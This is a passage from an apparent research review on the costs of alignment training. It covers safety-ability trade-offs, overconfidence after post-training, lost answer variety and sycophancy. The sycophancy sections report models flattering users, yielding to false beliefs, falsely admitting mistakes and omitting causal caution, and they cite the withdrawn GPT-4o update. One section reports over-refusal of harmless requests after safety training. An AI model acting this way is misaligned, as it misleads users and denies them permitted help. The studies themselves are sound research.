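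Selecting heads with CAST also works alongside PCGrad. With all heads trained, PCGrad raised Llama's average ability from 36.78 to 59.71, and adding CAST raised it to 64.80. On Qwen, adding CAST to PCGrad left ability unchanged and improved safety by 3.3 points. The results aren't very consistent, though. PCGrad is supposed to protect ability, but when a random quarter of Qwen's heads were trained, the model scored 57.72 with PCGrad and 70.47 without it. Gaps of two or three points between choices of heads could easily be chance.

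### An unavoidable trade-off or inefficient training?

The trade-off frontier is the set of best possible combinations of safety and ability, where improving one means losing some of the other. A model short of the frontier could improve on one without losing any of the other, so at least part of its alignment tax comes from inefficient training.

Most of Llama's loss of ability was avoidable with the same model and data. Training all the heads lowered ability by 29.3 points, but training only the quarter with the least conflict lowered it by 4.8 and produced a slightly safer model. Adding PCGrad reduced the loss to 1.3 points, with safety about one point lower than when all heads were trained. The evidence from Qwen and Mistral is weaker because their safety fell too.

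Ordinary SFT is also inefficient because it trains a model equally on every token of an example, although only a few of them decide whether the model refuses. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, compared a small model with a copy that had been told to be safe. The two differed most in the first 10 tokens of an answer, and much less after about 30. In their training method, the model writes its own answers and learns to match the copy's probabilities at each token, so it changes little where the two already agree. Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, trained only on the tokens that matter for safety. They needed just 100 harmful examples and report minimal losses on five ability benchmarks.

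The method that Fu and colleagues used raised Qwen3-8B's average reasoning accuracy from 84.04% to 86.58%. The rise came entirely from two coding tests. One of them was HumanEval, where SafeChain also raised the score, probably without improving programming skill. Average accuracy on the other three tests, which cover mathematics and science, fell by about one point. In the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, the overall average fell from 51.72% to 47.98%, though ordinary SFT on answers the model had written itself lowered it further, to 44.32%.

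A method can improve the trade-off between helpfulness and safety without proving that the alignment tax can reach zero. In *BSO*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report a new training objective that improved both helpfulness and safety compared with earlier methods. They tested it on models with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters and used a reward model to score helpfulness. They didn't measure whether the models lost skill in mathematics or coding, and results on such small models may not carry over to larger ones. They also found that a very heavy penalty for unsafe answers reduced helpfulness without making the model any safer.

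Theory doesn't settle whether safety training must reduce ability, either. In Young's account, the frontier depends on the angle between safety and capability, so the tax could be zero only if the two were perpendicular. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) derives limits for the reverse problem, in which training for a new capability weakens safety, so it doesn't set a minimum loss of ability from safety training. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that the evidence supports measuring safety and usefulness together, without assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

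A lasting trade-off is most likely in refusals. Unless a model can perfectly tell harmful requests from harmless ones, refusing more of the harmful ones will usually mean refusing more of the harmless ones too. After training by Fu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B gave far fewer harmful answers, but its refusal rate on one set of harmless requests rose from 0.5% to 11.3%. To fix that, the model would have to get better at judging which requests are dangerous, not just keep its mathematical ability.

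## Does alignment training hide what a model is unsure of?

Alignment training often hides what a model is unsure of. Models usually become overconfident during post-training, and some start giving the same answer almost every time, even when it is wrong. The effect varies greatly between models, and much of the information about uncertainty seems to remain inside the network.

### Two ways to measure uncertainty

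A language model assigns a probability to every token it might write next. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read off the probabilities of A, B, C and D and treat each one as the model's confidence in that option. For a longer answer, they can average the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote.

Researchers can also ask a model the same question many times. A model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so its answers vary. If 35 out of 50 answers name the same city, the model's confidence in that city is 70%. Researchers have to group different wordings of the same answer before counting, which is the hard part. They can also ask the model how sure it is, but its reply depends on how it has learned to talk about confidence.

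A model is well calibrated if answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct about 70% of the time. The usual measure sorts answers into bins by confidence and calculates the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = sum over bins of (n_b / N) × | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 75% of them right, then gives 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 60% of them right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 points.

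### Calibration before and after post-training

An early test in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* compared GPT-4's confidence with its accuracy on part of MMLU. The base model was highly calibrated, but post-training made its calibration significantly worse while barely changing its average exam score.

This still happens in newer models. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open-weight models on MMLU, counting the confidence in all four options of each question. The table compares the base models with the tuned versions in their usual chat format.

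| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.81 | 69.12 | 6.64 | 16.66 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.04 | 79.30 | 5.72 | 10.87 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.72 | 72.98 | 4.25 | 24.15 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.40 | 83.16 | 3.97 | 13.73 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.47 | 58.14 | 6.19 | 42.14 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 72.98 | 74.49 | 10.28 | 24.53 |

Every model became more accurate but worse calibrated. The chat format explains little of the calibration loss, since average expected calibration error rose by 13.1 points without the format and by another 2.7 with it. Calibration worsened less in the larger model of each family, but two sizes per family are too few to establish a trend.

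Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also showed models an answer and asked how likely it was to be correct. On average, models were 16 to 27 points more confident when the answer appeared as their own message than when it appeared as the user's, depending on how the researchers asked. Presenting answers as the user's improved calibration. But the models had to rate all four options, three of which were always wrong, so almost anything that lowered their confidence would have improved calibration.

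A similar pattern appears when confidence is measured from repeated answers. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers to each question and used the share of answers that matched the most common one as the model's confidence. They tested models of up to 72 billion parameters on trivia, difficult factual questions and mathematics. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, but many of the post-trained ones were overconfident.

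Step-by-step reasoning, like post-training, can upset calibration. Base models became underconfident when they reasoned this way about mathematics. Their most common answer was almost always right, but many of the other samples gave a different one.

### Why reward training produces overconfidence

Suppose a question has two plausible answers, and the first is right 60% of the time on questions like it. Pretraining penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the correct text. The average penalty is lowest, at about 0.67, when the model gives the two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%. If it gives them 99% and 1%, the average penalty rises to about 1.85.

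Rewarding a model for correct answers pushes it towards giving the same answer every time, however uncertain that answer is. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the first with a 60% chance of being correct and the second with a 40% chance, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. A model that always gives the first answer earns 0.6 on average, while one that gives the first 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time earns only 0.52 (0.6² + 0.4²).

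Nakkiran and colleagues develop the pretraining half of this argument into a theory and have proved parts of it. SFT uses the same kind of penalty as pretraining, so they expect it to preserve calibration better than DPO or reinforcement learning. Their results for Mistral-7B support this, as the DPO version was much worse calibrated than the base and SFT versions.

SFT can harm calibration, though. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used average token probabilities to measure confidence on TriviaQA, and found that every stage of post-training made Olmo2-7B's calibration worse. Its ECE was 16.3 points after SFT, 19.6 after DPO and 21.2 after reinforcement learning.

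The choice of reward also affects how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) tested three small models and found the most overconfidence when the reward depended only on correctness. Rewards based on the Brier score, the squared gap between confidence and outcome, produced well-calibrated models. The average Brier penalty is lowest when a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. For a model that is right 60% of the time, the penalty averages 0.40 if it claims to be certain and 0.24 if it claims 60% confidence.

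Even a good reward may not be enough to calibrate a model that starts out overconfident, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers the model produces. According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reasoning models start with stated confidence bunched at a few high values, and it stays there throughout training. An extra stage of supervised fine-tuning that taught models to use the whole range of confidence values reduced calibration errors across 16 benchmarks and kept accuracy similar.

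### Hidden or lost?

Tan and colleagues provide good evidence that post-training doesn't erase a model's uncertainty. They fed the tuned Olmo2-7B's answers to its base model and used the base model's probabilities as confidence scores. On TriviaQA, this cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 21.2 points to 2.7.

They then trained a simple linear map from the tuned model's internal activity to the base model's. With this map, they reduced the ECE to 3.1 points without running the base model on each new answer, so the tuned model's internal activity must still contain most of the information needed. The map worked less well on Natural Questions, another set of factual questions, where the ECE fell from 44.0 to 27.1.

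Post-training made this model's probabilities less reliable but its stated confidence somewhat more reliable. The ECE of its stated confidence on TriviaQA fell from 30.0 points after SFT to 22.7 after DPO and 20.5 after reinforcement learning, perhaps because the model got better at following the instruction to state its confidence.

Developers can also correct overconfidence afterwards by comparing a model's confidence with its accuracy on a sample of questions. *BAS* (2026) reports that this typically reduced ECE on SimpleQA from 60–90% to low single digits. But good calibration doesn't guarantee useful confidence scores. A model that gets 10% of questions right and always reports 10% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust.

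### Ten identical answers

Liu applies the term "alignment tax" to this second problem, in which confidence no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. The method is to sample several answers to a question, group them by meaning, and calculate

tax = 1 − (number of groups / number of answers)

Ten different answers give a tax of 0. Ten identical answers form one group and give 1 − 1/10 = 0.9, the highest possible value for ten samples. The formula doesn't compare the model with an unaligned one, so even a base model can have a small tax.

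In one of Liu's tests, a model correctly answered ten times that watermelon seeds pass harmlessly through the body. The tax was 0.9, and it would have been the same if the model had answered ten times that the seeds grow in the stomach. Software that uses disagreement among answers as a warning would treat the two cases as equally reliable. A model should repeat a correct answer, but some models are just as consistent when they are wrong.

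Liu rates each measure of uncertainty by the chance that it gives a higher uncertainty score to a random wrong answer than to a random right one. On questions where all the answers fall into one group, disagreement scores exactly 0.5, the same as a coin toss, and token probabilities did only slightly better, at 0.603. Over all 790 TruthfulQA questions the gap was smaller, with token probabilities at 0.599 and disagreement at about 0.55. On GSM8K, token probabilities scored 0.724, so the model's mathematical mistakes were easier to detect.

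For the main comparisons, Liu used 200 TruthfulQA questions and sampled ten answers to each:

| Model | Training | Questions with one group | Average number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3-14B | aligned | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Mistral-7B | base | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| Mistral-7B | SFT | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| Mistral-7B (Zephyr) | SFT, DPO | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | base | 0.0% | 9.46 |
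| Llama-3.1-8B (Tulu 3) | SFT | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Tulu 3) | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | 0.5% | 9.31 |

Qwen3-14B's average tax rose from 0.07 to 0.64 under Liu's formula. Results for the finished models ranged from 0.5% to 28.5% of questions, so a severe loss of variety is avoidable.

Liu concludes that DPO is the main cause, because the share of questions with one group rose more during DPO than during SFT in the Mistral models. The average number of groups, which Liu's formula uses, gives weaker support because it fell by about 0.6 during both SFT and DPO. In Tulu 3, it fell during SFT and recovered during later training. Qwen, which lost by far the most variety, has no public SFT-only version to test.

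### How far to trust these figures

Liu is an independent researcher who worked alone and tested compressed models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters. The results depend heavily on how long the answers are and how Liu groups them.

The main tests cut answers off at 40 tokens and grouped them by shared words. In a test on 50 questions, the share of questions for which all the aligned Qwen model's answers fell into one group dropped from 32% to 8% when Liu allowed 200 tokens. Longer answers share fewer words, so the grouping method explains some of that drop, but the base model's share stayed near zero at every length.

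Grouping answers by logical entailment (whether each answer implies the other) comes closer to comparing meanings than grouping them by shared words. With entailment, all the answers to a question fell into a single group on only 6% to 9% of the 200 questions, compared with 28.5% with shared words. With two embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can compare meanings, the figures were 78% and 92% on 50 questions answered by a Mistral model. The two embedding models hardly agreed on which questions had fewer groups, with a correlation of 0.033. This may well mean that at least one of them was grouping answers badly, though Liu treats it as independent confirmation.

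The correctness labels, which came from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, are also a problem. They matched TruthfulQA's reference answers 77.1% of the time, when chance alone would produce about 55%. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was a modest 0.487. Labeling errors make the warning scores less certain but don't affect the counts of identical answers. Nakkiran and colleagues add that TruthfulQA is an unusual test of uncertainty, because it consists of common misconceptions and their theory doesn't predict good calibration there even for base models.

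### Training data and lost variety

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), a broader study, found that the stage at which a model loses variety in its answers depends on the training data. It sampled 16 answers per prompt from versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks. The reasoning version lost 62% of the base model's variety in meaning during SFT and another 4% during DPO. The ordinary assistant lost 38% during SFT and another 23% during DPO. A version that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the base model's variety.

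Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the reasoning version lost so much variety during SFT because its training examples came from only two other models. Turning off its reasoning didn't restore it, so the loss is in the trained weights.

Some of this loss of variety is welcome, because a model that makes fewer mistakes also gives fewer different answers. On a set of Python tasks, only 38% of the lost variety was among correct answers, and the rest came from removing wrong ones. On IFEval, 83% was among correct answers. In creative writing, both finished models lost 63% of their variety, but an LLM judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

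*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) asked models for stories beginning "Once upon a time" and found that instruction-tuned models wrote much less varied stories than base models. Larger tuned models generally wrote less varied stories than smaller ones, so increasing model size doesn't seem to prevent this loss of variety.

### Why accuracy benchmarks miss the loss

Accuracy depends only on which answer a model gives. If its confidence in option A rises from 60% to 99%, it still picks A and its score doesn't change. A benchmark that samples one answer per question also doesn't measure whether the model would give the same answer if sampled again.

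Most benchmarks reward guessing. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that they usually give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A blind guess among four options therefore earns 0.25 points more on average than admitting ignorance. If wrong answers were scored −1, the same guess would average −0.5 points, so declining to answer would be better.

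The AA-Omniscience benchmark, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, counts guesses separately (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. A model's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions it guessed on, among those it didn't answer correctly.

A model can have a low rate and still know little. In one set of results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, 1%, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%. A model with a higher rate can also make fewer errors if it knows more. For example, a model that answers 67 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrong on half of the rest makes about 16 errors, while one that answers 30 correctly and guesses wrong on 30% of the rest makes 21.

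Hallucination rates measure how often current models guess when they don't know the answer. The rates don't show that alignment caused the guessing, because the models differ in size, data and every stage of training, and the results don't include their base versions.

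## Do warmer and more agreeable answers contain more errors?

Training a language model to sound warmer can make its answers less accurate. In the main experiment, warmth training raised the error rates of five models by about seven percentage points on average, and by more when users sounded sad or stated a false belief. The effect varies a lot, though. Some current models barely change their answers to suit the user, and many of the errors come from models that can give the right answer when asked differently.

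### How a slight preference grows

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or honest judgement. RLHF can teach it if the people who rate answers sometimes prefer agreement to correction. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain how training can turn a slight preference for agreement among raters into a strong tendency in the model.

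Reward models usually convert preferences into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) )

If raters choose an agreeing answer over a correction 55% of the time, the agreeing answer gets a score about 0.2 higher, because σ(0.2) is about 0.55. If RLHF then found the best possible balance between reward and the KL penalty, each answer's new probability would be proportional to

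π_old(y|x) × e^( r(x, y) / β )

where β is the strictness of the penalty, as before. With β at 0.1, a score advantage of 0.2 multiplies the odds of agreement by about 7.4. A model that agreed with a false belief 30% of the time before RLHF would agree 76% of the time afterwards. If raters had preferred the correction 55% of the time instead, agreement would have fallen to about 5%. Training amplifies whichever tendency the reward model favours.

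Shapira and colleagues point out that a model that is already confident of the facts is much harder to shift. In the same example, a model that agreed 1% of the time would rise to 7%. But this resistance depends on a fairly strict penalty. With β at 0.02, the same formula gives a rise from 1% to over 99%, though real training may stop well short of that.

The reward model's scores for agreeing answers also vary, which the example ignores. Under strong optimization, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can increase sycophancy even if corrections score better on average. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues often found a gap in reward between agreement and correction, and the gap predicted which way the model's behaviour would move. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its starting level.

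### Do raters really prefer agreement?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provide the best-known evidence in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views. They then fitted a statistical model to predict which answer the human rater had preferred. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

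Sharma and colleagues also tested 266 misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a convincing sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually gave a higher score to a correction that explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also favoured the explained correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

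This was a demanding test, because the researchers had picked each sycophantic answer as the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts. The raters didn't hold the misconceptions and couldn't look anything up, so their mistakes show that a well-written falsehood can fool people. That is a different problem from people liking answers that agree with them, but either would train a reward model to favor some false answers.

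Optimizing against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Using it to choose the best of up to 32 answers made a model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model repeated users' mistakes more often and gave more biased feedback. It was already sycophantic before this stage, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed too.

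Agreement is often the right response, so counting all of it as sycophancy exaggerates the problem. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated valid claims from invalid ones in three collections of human preferences. The table shows how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the alternative, how often it was less agreeable, and the difference in percentage points. The last column gives that difference for invalid claims about morals or relationships.

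| Dataset | More agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap on invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | 10.6 | 3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | 8.6 | 23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the gap was 14.5 points on valid factual claims, so some of the preference that Sharma and colleagues found in the same dataset was probably for agreement with users who were right. Chatbot Arena is more worrying because its raters, members of the public comparing chatbots, strongly favoured agreement on moral claims that deserved a challenge. Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries to study differences in values, shows almost no preference for agreement, so the rating process evidently has a large effect.

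Developers can also introduce the problem without human raters, by asking an LLM judge to reward pleasant qualities. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write marking instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for supportiveness penalized answers that "challenge the user's position", although nobody had asked for that. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B separately on 20 sets of such instructions. On average, the resulting models agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% after training on instructions that favoured the opposite qualities. The difference is small, and the researchers had picked these 20 values because they seemed likely to cause trouble. Randomly chosen values sometimes raised the rate of inappropriate agreement and sometimes lowered it.

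### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 25, 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind it. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published before that account, the company promised to change its training methods and system prompts to steer the model away from such behaviour.

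OpenAI's explanation resembles the mechanism that Shapira and colleagues describe. According to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI had made several changes at once, so we can't tell from this episode how much damage the ratings did by themselves. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* adds that internal tests missed the problem and that ChatGPT's new memory feature made it worse.

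Experimental evidence supports the claim about memory. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a message, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. Adding a profile did not change the models' parameters, so a product can become more sycophantic without further training.

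### Informing and pleasing

Psychologists had a mathematical account of polite speech before chatbots became popular. In a model that Yoon and colleagues published in 2020, a speaker chooses words by weighing three goals, which are to inform the listener, to make the listener feel good, and to come across as a certain kind of person. Murthy and Qian (2025), in *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, applied it to AI. The value of saying u when the truth is s is

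U(u; s) = ω_inf U_inf(u; s) + ω_soc U_soc(u) + ω_pre U_pre(u; φ)

Each ω is the weight on one goal, and φ is the impression the speaker wants to give, from purely kind (0) to purely informative (1). The speaker chooses u with probability proportional to e^(α U), where α sets how reliably the speaker picks the option with the highest U.

Suppose a friend asks about an awful cake, leaving aside the third goal. "It's terrible" might score 2 for informing and 0 for pleasing, "It's amazing" might score 0 and 2, and "It isn't amazing" might score 1.2 on both. If each goal has a weight of 0.5, the indirect answer is best, with a total of 1.2 against 1 for each of the others. If informing has a weight of 0.9, "It's terrible" is best, with a total of 1.8. People asked to be both kind and informative tend to choose the indirect wording, which is gentle but still lets the listener work out the truth.

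Murthy and Qian inferred from the choices of several language models how much weight they gave to informing the listener, pleasing the listener and appearing kind. By default, reasoning models put informing ahead of pleasing. But a prompt to make the listener feel good shifted them much further than it shifts people, and they then gave high weight to appearing kind and low weight to informing. Murthy and Qian also tracked two small models through preference training with different data and algorithms. Most of the change in weights happened in the first quarter of training. Models trained on HH-RLHF ended up giving less weight to informing than models trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-written feedback.

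The cake example shows that agreeableness can conflict with accuracy when the user is wrong. The model then has to give up some of one, unless it can find a kind way to state the correction. If the user is right, one answer can both inform and please. But these experiments infer priorities from a choice of phrases about things like cakes, and don't count factual errors.

### Training five models to be warm

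Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) counted errors in warmer answers for *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They started with five models that could already follow instructions (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o). For training data, they took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's 3,667 answers in a warmer style. They told it to use more empathy, informality and validation of feelings while keeping the meaning and facts exactly the same, then checked a random 50 rewrites against the originals.

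The researchers then fine-tuned each model on the warm answers. They measured a text's warmth by using GPT-2, an older language model, to compare how likely the text was after phrases such as "My friend said" with how likely it was after phrases such as "The stranger said". Warmth rose sharply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they used the versions from that point. Human raters also found these versions warmer than the originals.

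The main tests had 500 questions each, except Disinfo, which had 125. Ibrahim and colleagues rewrote the medical exam questions as ordinary requests, for example changing "a 15-year-old boy" to "my brother". The models answered in their own words instead of choosing from a list. The table shows how many percentage points the error rate rose after warmth training, averaged over the five models.

| Test | Subject | Increase in errors |
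|---|---|---|
| MedQA | medical problems | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | popular falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | conspiracy theories and other disinformation | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | general trivia | 4.9 |

The original models made errors on 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the test. After accounting for differences between models and tests, the researchers estimated an average increase of 7.43 percentage points. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any average in the table. Those larger figures presumably come from particular models, or from messages that also contained emotions or false beliefs, so they are a poor guide to the increase on plain questions.

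### Sad users and false beliefs

Ibrahim and colleagues repeated the questions with an added sentence about the user's feelings, relationship with the model or stakes in the answer. In other versions, the user also suggested a wrong answer, such as that London is the capital of France. The table shows the difference in error rate between the warm and original models.

| Message | Gap in percentage points |
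|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 |
| With an emotion | 8.9 |
| With sadness | 11.9 |
| With high or low stakes | 7.4 |
| With admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| With a false belief | 11.0 |
| With a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness changed the gap more than any other single context. Anger, happiness and closeness did not change it significantly, so the effect isn't common to all emotions. People are also reluctant to contradict a friend who is struggling, and the models may have learned this from human writing, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

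Both versions of each model were less accurate when users expressed false beliefs, but the warm version's accuracy fell more. More than half of the accuracy gap between the versions was present even when users expressed no belief. The rise in errors on TriviaQA is hard to explain as agreement, since a plain trivia question contains no belief to agree with. Warmth training seems to have caused some errors by making models more sycophantic and others in some different way.

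### Was warmth the cause?

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13. They made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition tested, and 79% of these differences were statistically significant. This is strong evidence that the style of the training answers mattered. The comparison is less exact for GPT-4o, because its cold training needed a lower learning rate to stay stable.

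Warm and original models scored similarly on the general benchmarks MMLU and GSM8K, except that the smallest model, Llama-8B, lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Refusal rates for harmful requests were also similar. A developer who ran only these tests would probably conclude that warmth training had not made the models worse.

Warm answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and short answers tended to contain slightly more errors. But when the researchers adjusted for length, the average increase in error rate only fell from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

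These results are convincing largely because each question had a known answer. GPT-4o marked the responses against a reference answer instead of giving its own opinion of their honesty, so a charming but wrong answer should still be marked wrong. This method is more reliable than the truthfulness ratings in the audit of Gemini models. The researchers also changed the models' warmth themselves and gave both versions the same questions, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the gap.

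The marking may still have exaggerated some errors. On questions about popular myths, a warm answer can be so gentle that it never clearly rejects the myth. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), the Oxford Internet Institute's short summary of the research, gives the example of whether coughing prevents a heart attack. Most models answer that this is a hoax, but a warmer one might begin, "Coughing is an interesting response when someone is experiencing a heart attack". A marker could reasonably fail that answer as misleading even if it contains no plainly false statement. This problem matters much less for trivia and medical questions, where errors also rose. Ibrahim and colleagues compared GPT-4o's marks with human judgements on 470 answers, half of them from the four main tests.

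It is uncertain how far the result applies to commercial chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning on rewritten answers, while large companies use more elaborate training and could reward accuracy and warmth together. Messages that combine sadness, a false belief and a factual question may also be rare. But many small companies that build companion apps probably use this kind of simple fine-tuning.

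### Caution that disappears when users want a plan

Accuracy also includes admitting what the evidence can't show. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) tested whether models warn users that a correlation doesn't prove a cause. In one of six scenarios, a firm's staff wrote reports 40% faster after it adopted AI, but the firm had improved its workflow at the same time. For each scenario, Okumura asked the model to examine the data "from the perspective of causal relationships" in an academic version, and to give advice on a management decision, in a form suitable for a meeting, in a practical version.

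Each of four models answered each version ten times. An answer counted as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as another possible cause or the lack of a comparison group. In a second experiment, Okumura repeated the practical requests and then asked the model to reconsider its judgement from a causal perspective. The table shows the percentage of cautious answers.

| Model | Academic request | Practical request | After being asked to reconsider |
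|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 16.7 | 93.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100.0 | 18.3 | 98.3 |
| GPT 5.5 | 100.0 | 16.7 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7 | 6.7 | 73.3 |

Nearly all the cautious answers to practical requests came from one scenario, in which the user asked how to judge whether to adopt AI. In the other five scenarios, users had already chosen a direction and wanted help proposing, explaining or carrying it out, and only one of the 200 answers was cautious.

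Okumura thinks that a drive to be helpful suppresses the models' caution. The experiment clearly shows that they can identify these problems, but it is weaker evidence about why they stay silent. The academic request and the follow-up both mentioned causal relationships, while the practical request didn't, so the models may just discuss causes when someone brings them up. A better comparison would add the same phrase to the practical request from the start. Testing a base model would also help, because without one we can't tell whether alignment training made the omission more common.

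There are other reasons to be cautious about the exact percentages. All six scenarios were about companies adopting AI, and all the prompts were in Japanese. Claude Opus 4.7 marked every answer, including its own. Okumura independently marked 50 of its answers and agreed with its marks on 90% of them, but didn't check the other models' answers. Marking errors can't easily explain a drop of more than 80 points in every model. But leaving out a warning is different from stating something false, so the study shouldn't count as another measurement of factual errors.

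### Knowledge lost, or not expressed?

Models make many of these errors despite having the relevant knowledge. Sharma and colleagues confirmed that each assistant could name the poets of 15 famous poems, then asked it to analyse each poem in a prompt that named the wrong poet. The assistants often repeated the user's mistake. Some also gave up correct answers when a user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

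The same reasoning applies to part of the warmth experiment. Ibrahim and colleagues asked each question with and without a false belief, so the additional errors come from questions the model answered correctly when the user expressed no belief. They also used a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation, to tell three of the original models to be warm. This lowered accuracy by up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama-70B when users stated false beliefs. A prompt can't erase knowledge because it doesn't change any parameters, though its effect was smaller and less consistent than that of fine-tuning.

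The reason warm models got plain questions wrong is less clear. Their steady MMLU scores suggest that most of them didn't lose much general knowledge, but MMLU uses different questions and is multiple choice. The researchers could test this more directly by giving the warm models the same trivia and medical questions as multiple choice, or by telling them to answer bluntly. If the errors disappeared, the models would still have the knowledge, but if they remained, fine-tuning might have damaged it or made it harder to retrieve.

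A wrong answer is equally bad for users whether the model has lost the knowledge or failed to express it. But the difference matters to developers, who may be able to correct a failure to express knowledge with a prompt or a second check of the answer. Restoring lost knowledge would probably require more training.

Following someone else's wrong answer isn't always an attempt to please. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models yes-or-no questions and told them how other people or AI models had answered. On their own, the models answered 88% to 96% of reading and reasoning questions correctly. When told that nine experts had all given the same wrong answer, they followed it on 37% of the reading questions and 39% of the reasoning questions. When the same wrong answers were attributed to nine friends or nine other AI models, they followed them only about 16% of the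 time, not far above the rate at which they would have made those mistakes anyway.

If the models were mainly trying to please the user, they should defer to the user's friends as well. Their preference for experts looks more like a rule about whom to believe, and often a sensible one. It failed here because the researchers made the experts right only half the time and gave the models no way to detect this. Tests of sycophancy therefore need to separate social pressure from evidence. A doctor who reports a diagnosis provides a good deal of evidence, far more than a user who says "I think the answer is London".

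### Models that hardly defer

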